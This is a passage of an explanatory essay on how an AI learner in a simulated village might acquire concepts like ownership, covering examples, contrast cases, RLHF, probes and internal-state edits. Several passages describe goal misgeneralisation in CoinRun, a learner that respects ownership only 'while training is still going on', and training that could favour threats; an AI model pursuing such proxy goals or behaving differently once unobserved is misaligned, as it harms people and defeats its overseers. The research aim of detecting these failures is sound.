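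Boyer's account in *Ownership psychology as a cognitive adaptation* (2022) depends less on explicit rules. He argues that intuitions such as "this is hers" come from two cognitive systems working together, one for competing over resources, which many species have, and one for mutually beneficial cooperation, such as sharing and trade. He uses them to explain disputes over land as well as odder cases, such as whether people own their seats on a bus. If he is right, a village with both rivalry and cooperation might lead the learner to something close to ownership without anyone stating a rule. However, it is unclear whether two such simple systems can explain why an object's history, which distinguishes a loan from a gift, matters so much.

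### How children judge who owns what

Young children are good at working out who owns what. *Exploring the first possessor bias in children* describes the links between people and property as invisible and abstract, but reports that two-year-olds can keep track of owners. *Who Is the Rightful Owner?* summarises research finding that preschoolers tend to think an unowned object belongs to whoever first possessed it, and accept that someone can become the owner by working on it. Two-year-olds believe a person who says a toy is hers. Three-year-olds can infer that a toy belongs to whoever gives others permission to play with it, and by six, children apply the same principle to ideas.

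The learner cannot understand a spoken claim, but it could see who held a tool first, who made it, and whom others wait for before using it. These cues can conflict. In *Chinese preschoolers’ ownership reasoning based on first possession heuristic*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2021) told three- to six-year-olds stories about newly discovered objects in which first possession pointed to one owner and labour to another. A learner that had picked up only one cue would misidentify the owner in some of these cases.

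Children are an imperfect guide to an agent without language, since most start using possessive words by the age of two. Evidence from infants avoids that problem, but Tatone (2023), in *What do infants need an ownership concept for?*, argues that simpler concepts of possession are enough for infants' early reasoning about how to divide resources. The learner might likewise pass many tests of ownership with only a concept of who has what.

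### What the village would teach

Training favours whatever helps with prediction, and modelling other villagers' aims helps. If Ana always walks to the same bush, the learner can memorise her route, but once Ben blocks the path, it will predict her movements better if it represents that she wants berries.

The learner has less reason to represent how well Ana is doing. Hunger and injury change how she moves and fights, so it may track those. But a slow poison wouldn't change the learner's predictions if it affected Ana only after she was out of sight. Ana can also want something that is bad for her, such as a berry that makes her ill. A learner that tracks only her aims would count taking the berry away as a loss to her.

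Causation and baselines become useful to the learner if the villagers' reactions depend on them. If villagers hit back at whoever struck them, rather than at whoever is nearest, the learner must track who did what. If they get angry over a missing gift only when they had come to expect one, the learner has a reason to represent their expectations.

The pressure to learn the concept of ownership can be weak. Suppose half of the axes lying in the fields are owned, and that taking an owned axe leads to a chase 90% of the time, while taking an unowned one does so 10% of the time. A learner that cannot tell them apart will expect a chase half the time, and its average prediction error will be 1 bit per axe taken. If it can tell them apart, the error falls to about 0.47 bits. But if someone takes an axe only once in 10,000 steps, the improvement averages about 0.00005 bits per step, and the learner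 may gain more by predicting the texture of the grass. The pressure is greater if the learner often loses 30 seconds of eating to a chase.

Even strong pressure of this kind teaches the learner only which axes are dangerous to take. If Ana is too weak to chase anyone, her axes will look like unowned ones. The learner has a reason to count them as hers only if others act on her behalf, perhaps by chasing the thief or refusing to trade with him. Long delays also help, because the learner has to remember a loan if Ana demands her axe back days later.

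Groups of learning agents have developed behaviour that resembles dealing in property. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports barter, and *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports exchange and tolerated theft. Neither behaviour requires a concept of a right. An agent can barter if it expects to get a flint by handing over a berry, and it may tolerate a theft because fighting would leave it worse off than losing the food. A better test for that concept would be to leave two identical axes unattended, one owned and one not, and see whether an agent that takes both hides only the owned one.

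The learner could learn more from punishment by the whole group than from the owner's own reaction. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) studies this kind of learning. In the village, an agent that learned this way could come to respect a weak owner's axe, but it would also learn any pointless ban the group enforced. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) instead has agents infer shared rules by Bayesian induction, weighing candidate rules by how well they fit what the agent has observed. Such an agent has the idea of a rule in its ontology from the start, whereas the village learner would have to develop it.

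### From physical to institutional concepts

The concepts in this analysis can be roughly ordered by what depends on what. Physical concepts such as axe and holding come first, then mental ones such as wanting and suffering, then institutional ones such as lending and owning. Villagers cannot accept a rule about axes unless they have attitudes, and their attitudes have to be about something. Harm is mainly a mental concept, but its baseline can be institutional, as with the waiter's tip.

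The evidence that concepts later in the order are harder to learn is poor. Pigeons had far more trouble with the inside of a curve, a purely physical relation, than with people. Children keep track of who owns what well before they pass the standard tests for understanding false beliefs. Both comparisons are imperfect, because people have a characteristic look and two-year-olds may be relying partly on simpler ideas of possession. Still, both count against ranking difficulty by subject matter alone.

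How hard a concept is to learn probably depends on how much of it is visible in the present scene, how far back the learner has to remember, and how much the learner gains by getting the answer right. If makers carve a mark on their axes and the whole village chases thieves, the learner could find it easier to learn to tell who owns an axe than whether a quiet villager is unhappy.

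## Teaching a concept by examples and contrasts

If life in the village gives the learner too little reason to track ownership, the learner's designers can try to teach the concept directly. They pick scenes, label each one yes or no depending on whether the concept applies, and train the learner to give the same answers. Parents teach children words similarly, by pointing at things. However, many concepts will fit the labels, whatever scenes the designers pick.

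### Why examples leave a concept open

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and one of them says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might mean a brief stage in a rabbit's life, or undetached rabbit parts. Pointing won't settle it, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts.

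Nelson Goodman's 1955 example concerns cases that nobody has seen yet. Something is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both words equally well, but they lead to different predictions about the colour of an emerald first examined after that date.

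Rival concepts like Quine's are fairly harmless in the village. If the designers penalise harm to villagers, the penalty will apply in the same scenes whether the learner represents villagers or undetached villager parts. The difference would matter if the penalty grew with the number of things harmed, since a villager has many parts. Rival concepts like Goodman's are more dangerous. A learner could acquire the concept "belongs to another villager, and training is still going on", and no example could rule it out, because all the examples come from training.

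Labelled examples can leave a very large number of rival concepts. Suppose the learner describes each scene by 10 yes-or-no features, such as whether it is dark and whether the tool's maker is nearby. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible situations. A concept can include or exclude each of them, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible concepts. If the designers label 100 distinct situations, 924 remain unlabelled and 2⁹²⁴ concepts (about 10²⁷⁸) still fit. Exactly half of those concepts include any given unlabelled situation, so a learner with no preference among the concepts would have learned nothing about that situation from the labels.

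The argument has three premises:

1. The labelled examples are the learner's only evidence about the concept.
2. The examples fit many concepts, which disagree about new cases.
3. Nothing except the evidence favours one of these concepts over another.

It follows that the learner has no basis for sorting new cases. But pigeons and people do sort new cases well, and the second premise is arithmetic, so at least one of the other premises must be false of them.

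### Preferences that the learner brings

The third premise is false of every learner that generalises, because the way a learner is built makes it favour some concepts over others. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Training had given the agent no reason to prefer one to the other, but it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Something about the network or the training method made it favour colour over shape.

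Children, by contrast, tend to rely on shape. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) describes research in which two-year-olds extended a new name to objects of the same shape, rather than to objects with the same texture, size or colour. Other studies suggest that children expect a new word to refer to a whole object and to things of the same kind. Three-year-olds who learned that a German shepherd was a "fep" were more likely to apply the word to a poodle than to a bone.

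Preferences like these would lead a learner to reject most of Quine's rival meanings, but they don't help much with ownership. They concern names for kinds of objects, and an axe that belongs to Ana can look exactly like one that belongs to nobody. The maze agent also shows that a learner's preferences can differ from ours. If its designers had wanted it to learn the concept of a line, it would have learned the wrong concept from good examples.

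In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), the philosopher David Lewis argued that some properties are more natural than others. Things that share a perfectly natural property, such as a particular mass or charge, resemble each other, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones. On this view, if people's use of a word fits both green and grue, the word means green because green is the more natural property. This also rejects the third premise, but it bases the preference for green on the properties themselves rather than on anyone's mind.

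Even if Lewis is right about what words mean, it's unclear how naturalness would affect the training of a neural network. A network may well favour simple functions of its input, but what is simple to compute from an image need not be simple in terms of physics. Ownership is also a poor candidate for a natural property. It has to be defined in terms of makers, gifts and the rules of the village, while "is nearest to" needs only distances. A learner that always preferred the more natural property would therefore prefer the proxy to ownership.

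A defender of Lewis could reply that ownership is still more natural than "ownership until next Tuesday". That seems right, and a learner that prefers more natural concepts would avoid Goodman's kind of rival. But the designers would still have to rule out plainer rivals such as "is holding" and "is nearest to".

### Learning from positive examples alone

Xu and Tenenbaum wanted to explain how children learn a word from a few examples of what it applies to, without hearing what it doesn't apply to. They proposed that how the teacher chose the examples is also evidence of the word's meaning.

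Their ideal learner starts with a set of hypotheses about what the word covers. It gives each hypothesis *h* a prior probability *p*(*h*), which expresses how plausible *h* is before any examples. After seeing a set of examples *X*, the learner applies Bayes' rule:

*p*(*h* | *X*) ∝ *p*(*X* | *h*) × *p*(*h*).

If the teacher draws examples at random from the things the word covers, each of those things has a chance of 1/|*h*| of coming up, where |*h*| is the number of things *h* covers. For *n* examples,

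*p*(*X* | *h*) = (1/|*h*|)ⁿ

if *h* covers them all, and 0 otherwise. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. A narrow hypothesis that fits the examples gains on a broad one with every further example, because it would be a strange coincidence for a broad concept to keep producing examples from the same small corner.

People seem to reason like this. In one experiment, 22 students saw photographs of objects with made-up names and chose the other objects they thought each name applied to. After one example, such as a Dalmatian, they chose 76% of the available matches at the level of "dog". After three examples of the same narrow kind, such as three Dalmatians, they chose only 16% of those matches. The name could still have meant "dog" after three Dalmatians, but that meaning had become less likely.

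For ownership, suppose the designers have recorded 1,000 pairs, each of one villager and one tool at a particular moment. The villager owns the tool in 150 pairs, is holding it in 200, and is the nearest villager to it in 300. The designers show five positive examples, in all of which the villager owns the tool, is holding it and is nearest to it. If the three hypotheses (owning, holding and being nearest) have equal priors, their probabilities after the examples are proportional to (1/150)⁵, (1/200)⁵ and (1/300)⁵. A fourth hypothesis, that the villager both made the tool and is holding it, covers 100 pairs and also fits all five examples.

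| Hypothesis | Pairs covered | Probability with three hypotheses | Probability with four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns | 150 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Holds | 200 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Is nearest to | 300 | 0.02 | Below 0.01 |
| Made and holds | 100 | – | 0.86 |

With three hypotheses, the learner gets the right answer from five examples and no contrasts. Adding one narrower rival prevents this. To bring the probability of "owns" back to 0.79, the learner would need a prior for "owns" about 29 times as high as for each of its rivals.

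Xu and Tenenbaum point out that a learner that gave equal priors to every possible set of things would always choose the narrowest one, the set containing only the examples, and so would never generalise. The size principle therefore helps only a learner that already considers a fairly short list of sensible concepts. The participants in their experiments were people, who already had the concept of a dog.

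The other weak point is the assumption of random sampling. Owners holding tools they made are easy to find, so the designers might pick such scenes for convenience. A learner that assumed they were a random sample would reasonably conclude that the concept was "made and holds". If it assumed nothing about how the scenes were chosen, the four hypotheses would still be equally likely after five examples, or after 500. Ordinary training on yes-or-no marks doesn't apply the size principle, because it only corrects wrong answers, regardless of how the scenes were chosen.

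### Contrast cases and near misses

The designers can do much better with one carefully chosen scene. Ana made an axe and lent it to Ben, who is holding it while she sleeps at home. The designers label the pair of Ana and the axe "yes" and the pair of Ben and the axe "no". "Holds" and "is nearest to" both pick out Ben, and "made and holds" picks out nobody. All three contradict these labels, so their probabilities drop to zero, however high they were before.

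A rival concept that wasn't on the list can still fit the examples. Ana was the first to hold the axe, so "held it first" gives the right answers in this scene. To rule it out, the designers can add a scene in which Ana makes another axe and gives it to Ben, and mark Ben yes and Ana no. This also rules out "made it".

The loan and the gift may look identical by the time the designers label them, so this pair of scenes helps only a learner that remembers the handover. For a learner without that memory, the opposite labels are noise, and more examples of the same kind won't help.

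The computer scientist Patrick Winston introduced the idea of a near miss in 1970. *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* defines a near miss as a negative example very similar to a positive one. In *Learning*, a lecture at MIT, Winston (2010) explains the idea with an arch made of three blocks. A program sees an arch and describes it as two upright blocks supporting a third. It then sees the same three blocks without the support, and learns that this is not an arch. Only the support relations differ, so the program makes them a requirement in its description.

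A random negative example, such as a single block lying on a table, differs from an arch in too many ways to show which difference matters. In the village, the designers can make near misses by rewinding the simulation and changing one event. They could run the same afternoon with a gift and then with a loan, and label the scenes before other differences build up between the two runs.

Winston's program could detect that only one thing had changed because its description listed relations such as "supports". A neural network doesn't start with such a list. A small change in the story can alter thousands of pixels, or none, and the network may learn a side effect instead, such as Ben walking home faster when he has to return the axe. The designers would therefore need many near misses that share the relevant difference but vary in their side effects.

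### How many examples a good teacher needs

In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) studied how few examples a teacher needs. They assume that the learner considers a known class of concepts, and that the teacher must pick examples that rule out every concept in the class except the one being taught. The teaching dimension of the class is the minimum number of examples needed to teach its hardest concept.

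For some classes the number is small. Suppose the learner has the same 10 yes-or-no features but considers only conjunctions, which are concepts that require certain features to have certain values and ignore the rest. A conjunction can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible conjunctions. The designers want to teach a simple version of theft: another villager made the tool, that villager has never handed it to anyone, and the learner is carrying it away. The other seven features, such as darkness and rain, don't matter.

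The first two examples are thefts that differ in all seven irrelevant features. For example, one takes place on a dry day near the maker's hut and the other on a wet night far from it. Since both are thefts, the concept can't depend on any of those features. The other three examples start from one of these thefts, and each changes a different relevant feature. In one, the learner carries away a tool it made itself. In another, it carries away a tool that the maker has handed over, and in the third it leaves the tool where it is. None of these is theft, so each shows that the changed feature matters. The five examples single out one concept from 59,049.

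Goldman and Kearns prove that teaching a conjunction with *r* relevant features out of *n* takes *r* + 2 examples, or *n* + 1 if every feature is relevant, and that no shorter sequence is enough. In both cases, *r* of the examples are near misses. By comparison, a learner that considered all 2¹⁰²⁴ concepts definable over ten binary features would have to see all 1,024 situations.

Other classes of concepts can be taught only by going through every case. Suppose the designers want the learner to know that all 30 tools in the village have owners, but the learner also considers 30 rival concepts, each of which makes an exception for a different tool. Each example rules out just one rival, so the designers must show all 30 tools. Goodman's kind of rival creates the same difficulty, since "ownership, except in scene 734" fits every example except that scene, and there is a similar rival for every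 other scene. Contrast cases rule these out only one at a time, so the designers have to rely on the learner's own preference for concepts without arbitrary exceptions.

Finding the shortest teaching sequence is hard. Goldman and Kearns show that it is equivalent to a well-known computer science problem, covering a collection of objects with as few sets as possible, for which nobody knows a fast general method. A simple shortcut, always showing the example that removes the most remaining rivals, gets reasonably close. In the village, this would mean showing the loan first, which removes three rivals, and then the gift.

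To do this, the designers need to know which concepts the learner is considering, and ownership has to be one of them. With a neural network, they don't really know which concepts those are or whether ownership is among them. They have to imagine the rival concepts themselves, and if they thought of "holds" and "is nearest to", they could easily have missed "held it first".

### Asking about disputed cases

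One way to find unforeseen rivals is to let the learner choose examples it is uncertain about. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) compares ways of choosing examples for a concept that consists of a single threshold. In the village, the threshold might be the number of days after which an abandoned axe stops belonging to its owner. If the learner sees *n* axes at random, its error shrinks roughly as 1/*n*. If it can ask about particular axes, it can halve the remaining range each time, so its error shrinks as 1/2ⁿ. Ten questions leave about a thousandth of the range open, while ten random examples leave about a tenth. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, one on either side.

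The village learner can't ask about unclear cases in words, but software can pick out such cases for people to judge. The designers could train several classifiers on the same labelled scenes, run them all on new scenes, and show people the scenes where the classifiers disagree. If one classifier has learned "holds" and another "owns", they will disagree about the first borrowed object in the recordings, even if no designer had thought of loans.

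Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this idea in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), also with agents that had no language. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that looked better. Several networks learned to predict those choices and so supplied the reward. The software showed people the pairs on which the networks' predictions differed most, although this way of choosing pairs made some tasks harder to learn. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which would be awkward to define in code, from about 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time.

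People can recognise a backflip from a short clip, but ownership may depend on a handover weeks earlier, so people judging the village would need to see much more of each story. The method also fails without warning if all the networks make the same mistake. In each experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents trained from different random starting points generalised in the same wrong way. A group of learners that all preferred colour to shape would agree about the yellow gem, so nobody would ask a person about it.

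### Robots that learned who owned which block

In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018) taught a robot ownership rules from a few examples. Their system stores each rule in logical notation. One such rule forbids throwing away an object that anyone owns. The system also stores the probability that each person owns each object. When someone forbids or allows an action on a particular object, the system looks for a general rule that covers the forbidden cases and excludes the allowed ones.

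The system was tested in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three agents. Each agent owned five blocks, and the other five had no owner. The system had to learn three rules: not to throw away any owned block, not to pick up blocks belonging to agent 2, and not to collect red blocks. The results below show how often the learned rules correctly predicted what was allowed, averaged over 100 trials.

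| Share of permissions given | Owners known for certain | Owners uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| Half | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| A quarter | 78.7% | 76.1% |

A system that assumed everything was allowed would have scored 58.3%. In another test, the system tried to throw away every block it was allowed to, and was corrected after each mistake. It made 6.32 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a system that never learned.

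Given only a quarter of the permissions as examples, the system still predicted more than three quarters of the permissions correctly, but the rules it found often differed considerably in meaning from the real ones. Tan and colleagues say this is to be expected, because many rules fit a small set of examples. Their remedy is for a person to state the right rule, which isn't possible with the village learner.

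The system also had a much easier task than the village learner because its notation already included the relation "owned by". It had to find out who owned what and what people forbade as a result, whereas the village learner is meant to acquire the relation itself. The experiment shows how quickly examples can work when the right concept is already among the candidates, but it provides little evidence about how a learner could acquire that concept.

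Tan and colleagues' system also predicted who owned blocks whose owners it hadn't been told, using their position, colour and how recently each agent had touched them. After learning the owners of half the blocks, it was about 90% accurate on the rest. But the simulation placed each agent's blocks close together and had owners touch their blocks far more often than anyone else did, so a rule based on place and recent use was bound to do well. Such a rule would give the wrong owner for a borrowed axe, and the system couldn't represent borrowing, which Tan and colleagues left to future work.

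### Labels from the simulator

The village designers control the code that runs the world, so they have a source of examples that Tan and colleagues' robot wouldn't have in a real workshop. They could give each tool an owner tag, which the code would set when a villager makes the tool and change when that villager gives it away. Gifts and loans look the same, so the villagers' programs would also have to record which one the villager intended. The simulator could then label millions of scenes with almost no effort, including as many loans with absent owners as the designers want.

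These labels would teach the learner the programmer's definition of ownership, including its omissions. Suppose Ben threatens Ana with his axe until she hands over hers. If the code treats any permanent handover as a gift, the tag on her axe changes from Ana to Ben, though most people would say the axe is still Ana's. A tag with room for only one name is also wrong for an axe they made together. Similarly, a label for harm that covers only blows misses a poisoned berry.

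More data doesn't correct errors of this kind. If 1% of a million scenes show something handed over under threat and labelled a gift, the learner receives 10,000 examples that are wrong in the same way, and the better it learns, the more faithfully it will reproduce the error. The error also affects what the learner does. If it is penalised for taking an owned axe but not for threatening the owner into handing it over, training will favour threats.

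The designers can check the tag by asking people to judge a sample of scenes and seeing where they disagree with it. A random sample may contain very few threats, so it would be better to look for strange handovers. Even then, people can only object to what the simulator produces, so if no villager threatens another during the check, the gap in the code will go unnoticed until the learner discovers threats for itself.

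### Agents that ran past the coin

Perfect labels wouldn't be enough either. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues gave their agents 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched exactly what they wanted. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

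The agents had played many different levels, but in all of them "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Keeping the skills makes the failure worse. A learner that became confused outside its training village would probably steal little, but one that competently followed "take tools whose owners are not around" could steal a lot.

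Success rates can hide the failure. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels, and it got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often an agent would reach the coin just by passing it, got it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points isn't good evidence that the trained agent partly grasped the goal, because it could easily arise if that agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent did not look for the coin, and kept going right if it missed the coin.

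Langosco and colleagues also found that two parts of the same agent had learned different proxies. On 950 images, the critic's value estimates were much higher at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was in view. The critic seemed to assign high value to being at the wall there. When they made the wall permeable, the actor went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. It would have stopped at the wall if it had shared the critic's goal. Designers who looked only at the critic would have been wrong about what the agent would do.

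Langosco and colleagues added contrast cases by putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. This made the agents much more likely to go after the coin, even though the incentive was small. An agent that ignores the coin but still gets it in about 55% of such levels, as the baseline agent did, would lose less than 1% of the total reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of the level was also enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

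A few contrasts won't always be enough, though. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the top right corner. The agent kept using the corner as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large, even though the proxy was already unreliable. The cheese was still always near the corner, whereas in the 2% of CoinRun levels, running right could miss the coin altogether. The village designers should probably also leave some tools far from their owners, rather than just move the owners a few steps away.

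More recently, researchers have tried to find useful contrasts automatically. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues compared ordinary training on random levels with methods that seek out levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that follows a proxy does badly in levels where following the proxy doesn't achieve the goal, so these methods show it such levels more often. In simple grid worlds, agents trained this way were less likely to learn the wrong goal, though the methods didn't always work.

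*CoinRun* reports success with ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). The agent kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, without information about reward there, and learned to pursue the coin. Both approaches need levels in which the coin is somewhere other than the end. If the village simulator never separates owners from their tools, neither method will have contrast cases to work with.

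## Finding a concept inside the agent's network

The village learner may already represent ownership without being taught to, in which case its designers could use that representation instead of teaching the concept. They know what happened in every scene, so they can look for a pattern in its internal state that correlates with those facts.

### Fitting a probe

Suppose the designers want to know whether the learner represents that the axe in front of it belongs to another villager. They let it live in the village as usual and pick 10,000 moments when it is facing an axe. They save the learner's internal state *z* at each moment, which might contain 1,000 numbers, and label the moment 1 if the axe belongs to another villager and 0 if not. The learner never receives the labels, and its network doesn't change.

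The designers then fit a probe:

*p* = σ(*w*·*z* + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here *w* is a list of 1,000 weights, one for each number in *z*, and *w*·*z* is the sum of the numbers, each multiplied by its weight. The function σ turns the total into a probability *p* that the axe belongs to another villager. Fitting adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to the labels. The list *w* then gives a direction in the space of internal states, and *p* rises as the state moves in that direction. This kind of probe is called linear because it only takes a weighted sum of the numbers before applying σ.

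Next, the designers test the probe on new situations. These should come from runs of the village that weren't used in training, because two moments a second apart are almost identical, and a probe trained on one could get the other right by matching them. The test should also contain equal numbers of owned and unowned axes. If 90% of the axes belonged to others, a probe that always answered "yes" would be right 90% of the time.

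### What to compare the score with

Even a high score on new situations may have little to do with what the learner has learned, so the designers need comparisons.

One check on a probe is to shuffle the labels at random and fit it again. With nothing to learn, the probe should score about 50% on new moments, and a higher score would mean that the test moments had leaked into the fitting. Shuffling also shows how much a probe can memorise. With 1,000 weights, it can usually fit any labelling of 1,000 moments perfectly, so its success on the moments it was fitted to proves very little.

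A stricter version of this test gives each object its own random label. Probes on language models can score well by memorising individual words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that researchers therefore introduced control tasks, which give each distinct word a random label. The designers could likewise give each of the village's 30 tools a random label that stays the same in every scene. If the probe learns these labels as easily as the real ones, *z* identifies individual tools, and the ownership probe may have learned only a list of Ana's axes. The designers could check this by testing the probe on the same axe before and after Ana gives it away.

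The designers should also fit a probe to an untrained network with the same structure as the learner's but random weights. Its internal state still depends on the image, so a probe may be able to extract the answer from it. If this probe does as well as the one on the trained network, the trained network's score is no evidence that training produced the concept. A probe fitted to the raw image shows whether the answer was easy to extract from the image alone.

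Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, used all these comparisons except the one with labels attached to things. The study looked at IRIS and DIAMOND, two world models that had learned to predict Atari games. The concepts were quantities such as the ball's position, and Zhang scored each probe by

*R*² = 1 − (the probe's squared errors) / (the squared errors from always guessing the average).

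A perfect probe scores 1, guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative. These are the scores of linear probes in the game Breakout:

| What the probe was fitted to | Ball's horizontal position | Paddle's position |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.999 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 1.000 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.53 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.14 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | 0.999 |

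Only the scores for the ball show that the world models made an object's position easier for a probe to read than it was in the raw pixels. The scores for the paddle are better, but a probe could read the paddle's position just as well from the pixels.

### When the probe does the work

A network can make the information in its input more usable but can't add to it, just as decrypting an image makes it viewable without adding information. A sufficiently powerful probe could therefore compute ownership itself from whatever traces of the learner's observations survive in *z*, and its score would measure the probe instead of the learner. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) gives this as the reason for restricting probes to simple functions.

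But simple probes can miss information that *z* contains. Suppose *z* has one number for an axe's owner and another for its holder, with 1 meaning Ana and 0 meaning Ben. The designers want to know whether someone other than the owner is holding the axe, so the probe should answer "yes" to (1, 0) and (0, 1) and "no" to (0, 0) and (1, 1). No linear probe can do this. The two "yes" cases require *w*₁ + *b* and *w*₂ + *b* to be positive, so their sum, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b*, must be positive. The two "no" cases require *b* and *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* to be negative, so the same sum must be negative. A slightly larger probe can combine the two numbers, but its success wouldn't show that the learner ever combines them.

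In Zhang's results for one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball's position scored −0.27, while a small neural network used as a probe scored 0.91. Zhang concludes that the layer encodes the position in a more complicated way than a linear probe can read. But DIAMOND has connections that carry earlier information straight to its later layers, so the neural network may have worked out the position itself. Fitting the same kind of network to the raw pixels would help settle this.

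### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) used probes to test whether the program had learned the concepts that human players use. AlphaZero's neural network passes a position through 20 layers, then outputs a probability for each possible move and a forecast of the game's result.

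The researchers used software to label positions with human concepts. Some concepts, such as king safety, came from the code of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and the researchers added 116 of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. The positions came from 100,000 recorded human games, none of which AlphaZero had trained on. For each concept, the researchers fitted a separate linear probe to every layer at many points in a training run of a million steps. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on about 30,000 others. A layer has 16,384 numbers, so they penalised large weights to make each probe rely on only a few of those numbers.

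Many human concepts were readable, including whether a player is in check or can capture the opponent's queen, and whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. For Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, *R*² was above 0.75 after ten layers from training step 64,000 onwards. Scores were generally low for the untrained network and for the raw position, and they were zero everywhere with random labels. Many concepts stayed hard to read until about step 32,000, then their scores rose quickly. In the trained network, scores typically rose through the early layers and levelled off after about the tenth. A second training run produced similar results.

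Some concepts, many of them about pawns, were never easy to read. Others became harder to read, such as Stockfish's measure of material (the value of the pieces each side has left), which was harder to read from the later layers late in training. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in an earlier and longer version of the study, suggest that the network either discards such information after using it or encodes it in a more complex form. Designers who probed only the last layer could therefore miss a concept that the network had used earlier.

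Like the monkeys' mistakes, the probes' mistakes were informative. The researchers looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score made its largest errors. In 12 of these, the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish can leave such captures out of this score because another part of its program looks ahead through exchanges. AlphaZero's network apparently has to do some of this looking ahead itself, so the probe seems to have found a slightly different concept from the one in the labels.

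McGrath and colleagues are careful about what all this proves. The network may contain something that merely goes along with the human concept, and testing on new positions doesn't help if the two go together there as well. No particular score marks the point where a concept is present. A low score for "threats" could mean that the network doesn't compute threats, or that it computes them and judges their seriousness differently from Stockfish. They also point out that probing says nothing about cause. (The reverse search, for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, is the subject of *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.)

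### Changing the internal state

To find out whether the learner uses what a probe reads, the designers can change the internal state and see what the learner does. The simplest change is a push along the probe's direction:

*z*′ = *z* + α*ŵ*,

where *ŵ* is *w* scaled to length 1 and α is the size of the push. To move the probe's answer from 0.1 to 0.9, the push has to raise *w*·*z* by about 4.4. The probe's answer is bound to change, since the designers chose the push for that purpose. The learner's behaviour will change only if the rest of its network depends on this direction.

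The designers should decide beforehand what change they expect. Suppose the learner normally picks up unowned axes at once, but takes owned ones only when nobody is around. If they push its state towards "belongs to another" while it faces an unowned axe with Ben nearby, it should leave the axe or wait for Ben to go. It should still eat when hungry. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) stresses that an edit should change the targeted information without corrupting the rest of the state. A large enough push in any direction could make the learner drop an axe, so the designers also need to try pushes of the same size in random directions.

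They could instead remove the information by subtracting from *z* its component along *ŵ*, then see what the learner can no longer do. If a behaviour doesn't change, the direction probably plays no part in it, although the learner may store the same information elsewhere. *Representation Without Control* (2026), a study of language models, describes earlier work in which a direction encoded a variable without controlling the model's choices.

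McGrath and colleagues warn that editing a network's internal numbers may produce a state unlike any that occurs in normal play, and the later layers may then produce meaningless results. Editing the board instead can change several concepts at once. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger also puts the king in check.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

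*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) extends the test to the agent's behaviour. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. Planning helps because a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent learned from rewards and had no separate world model.

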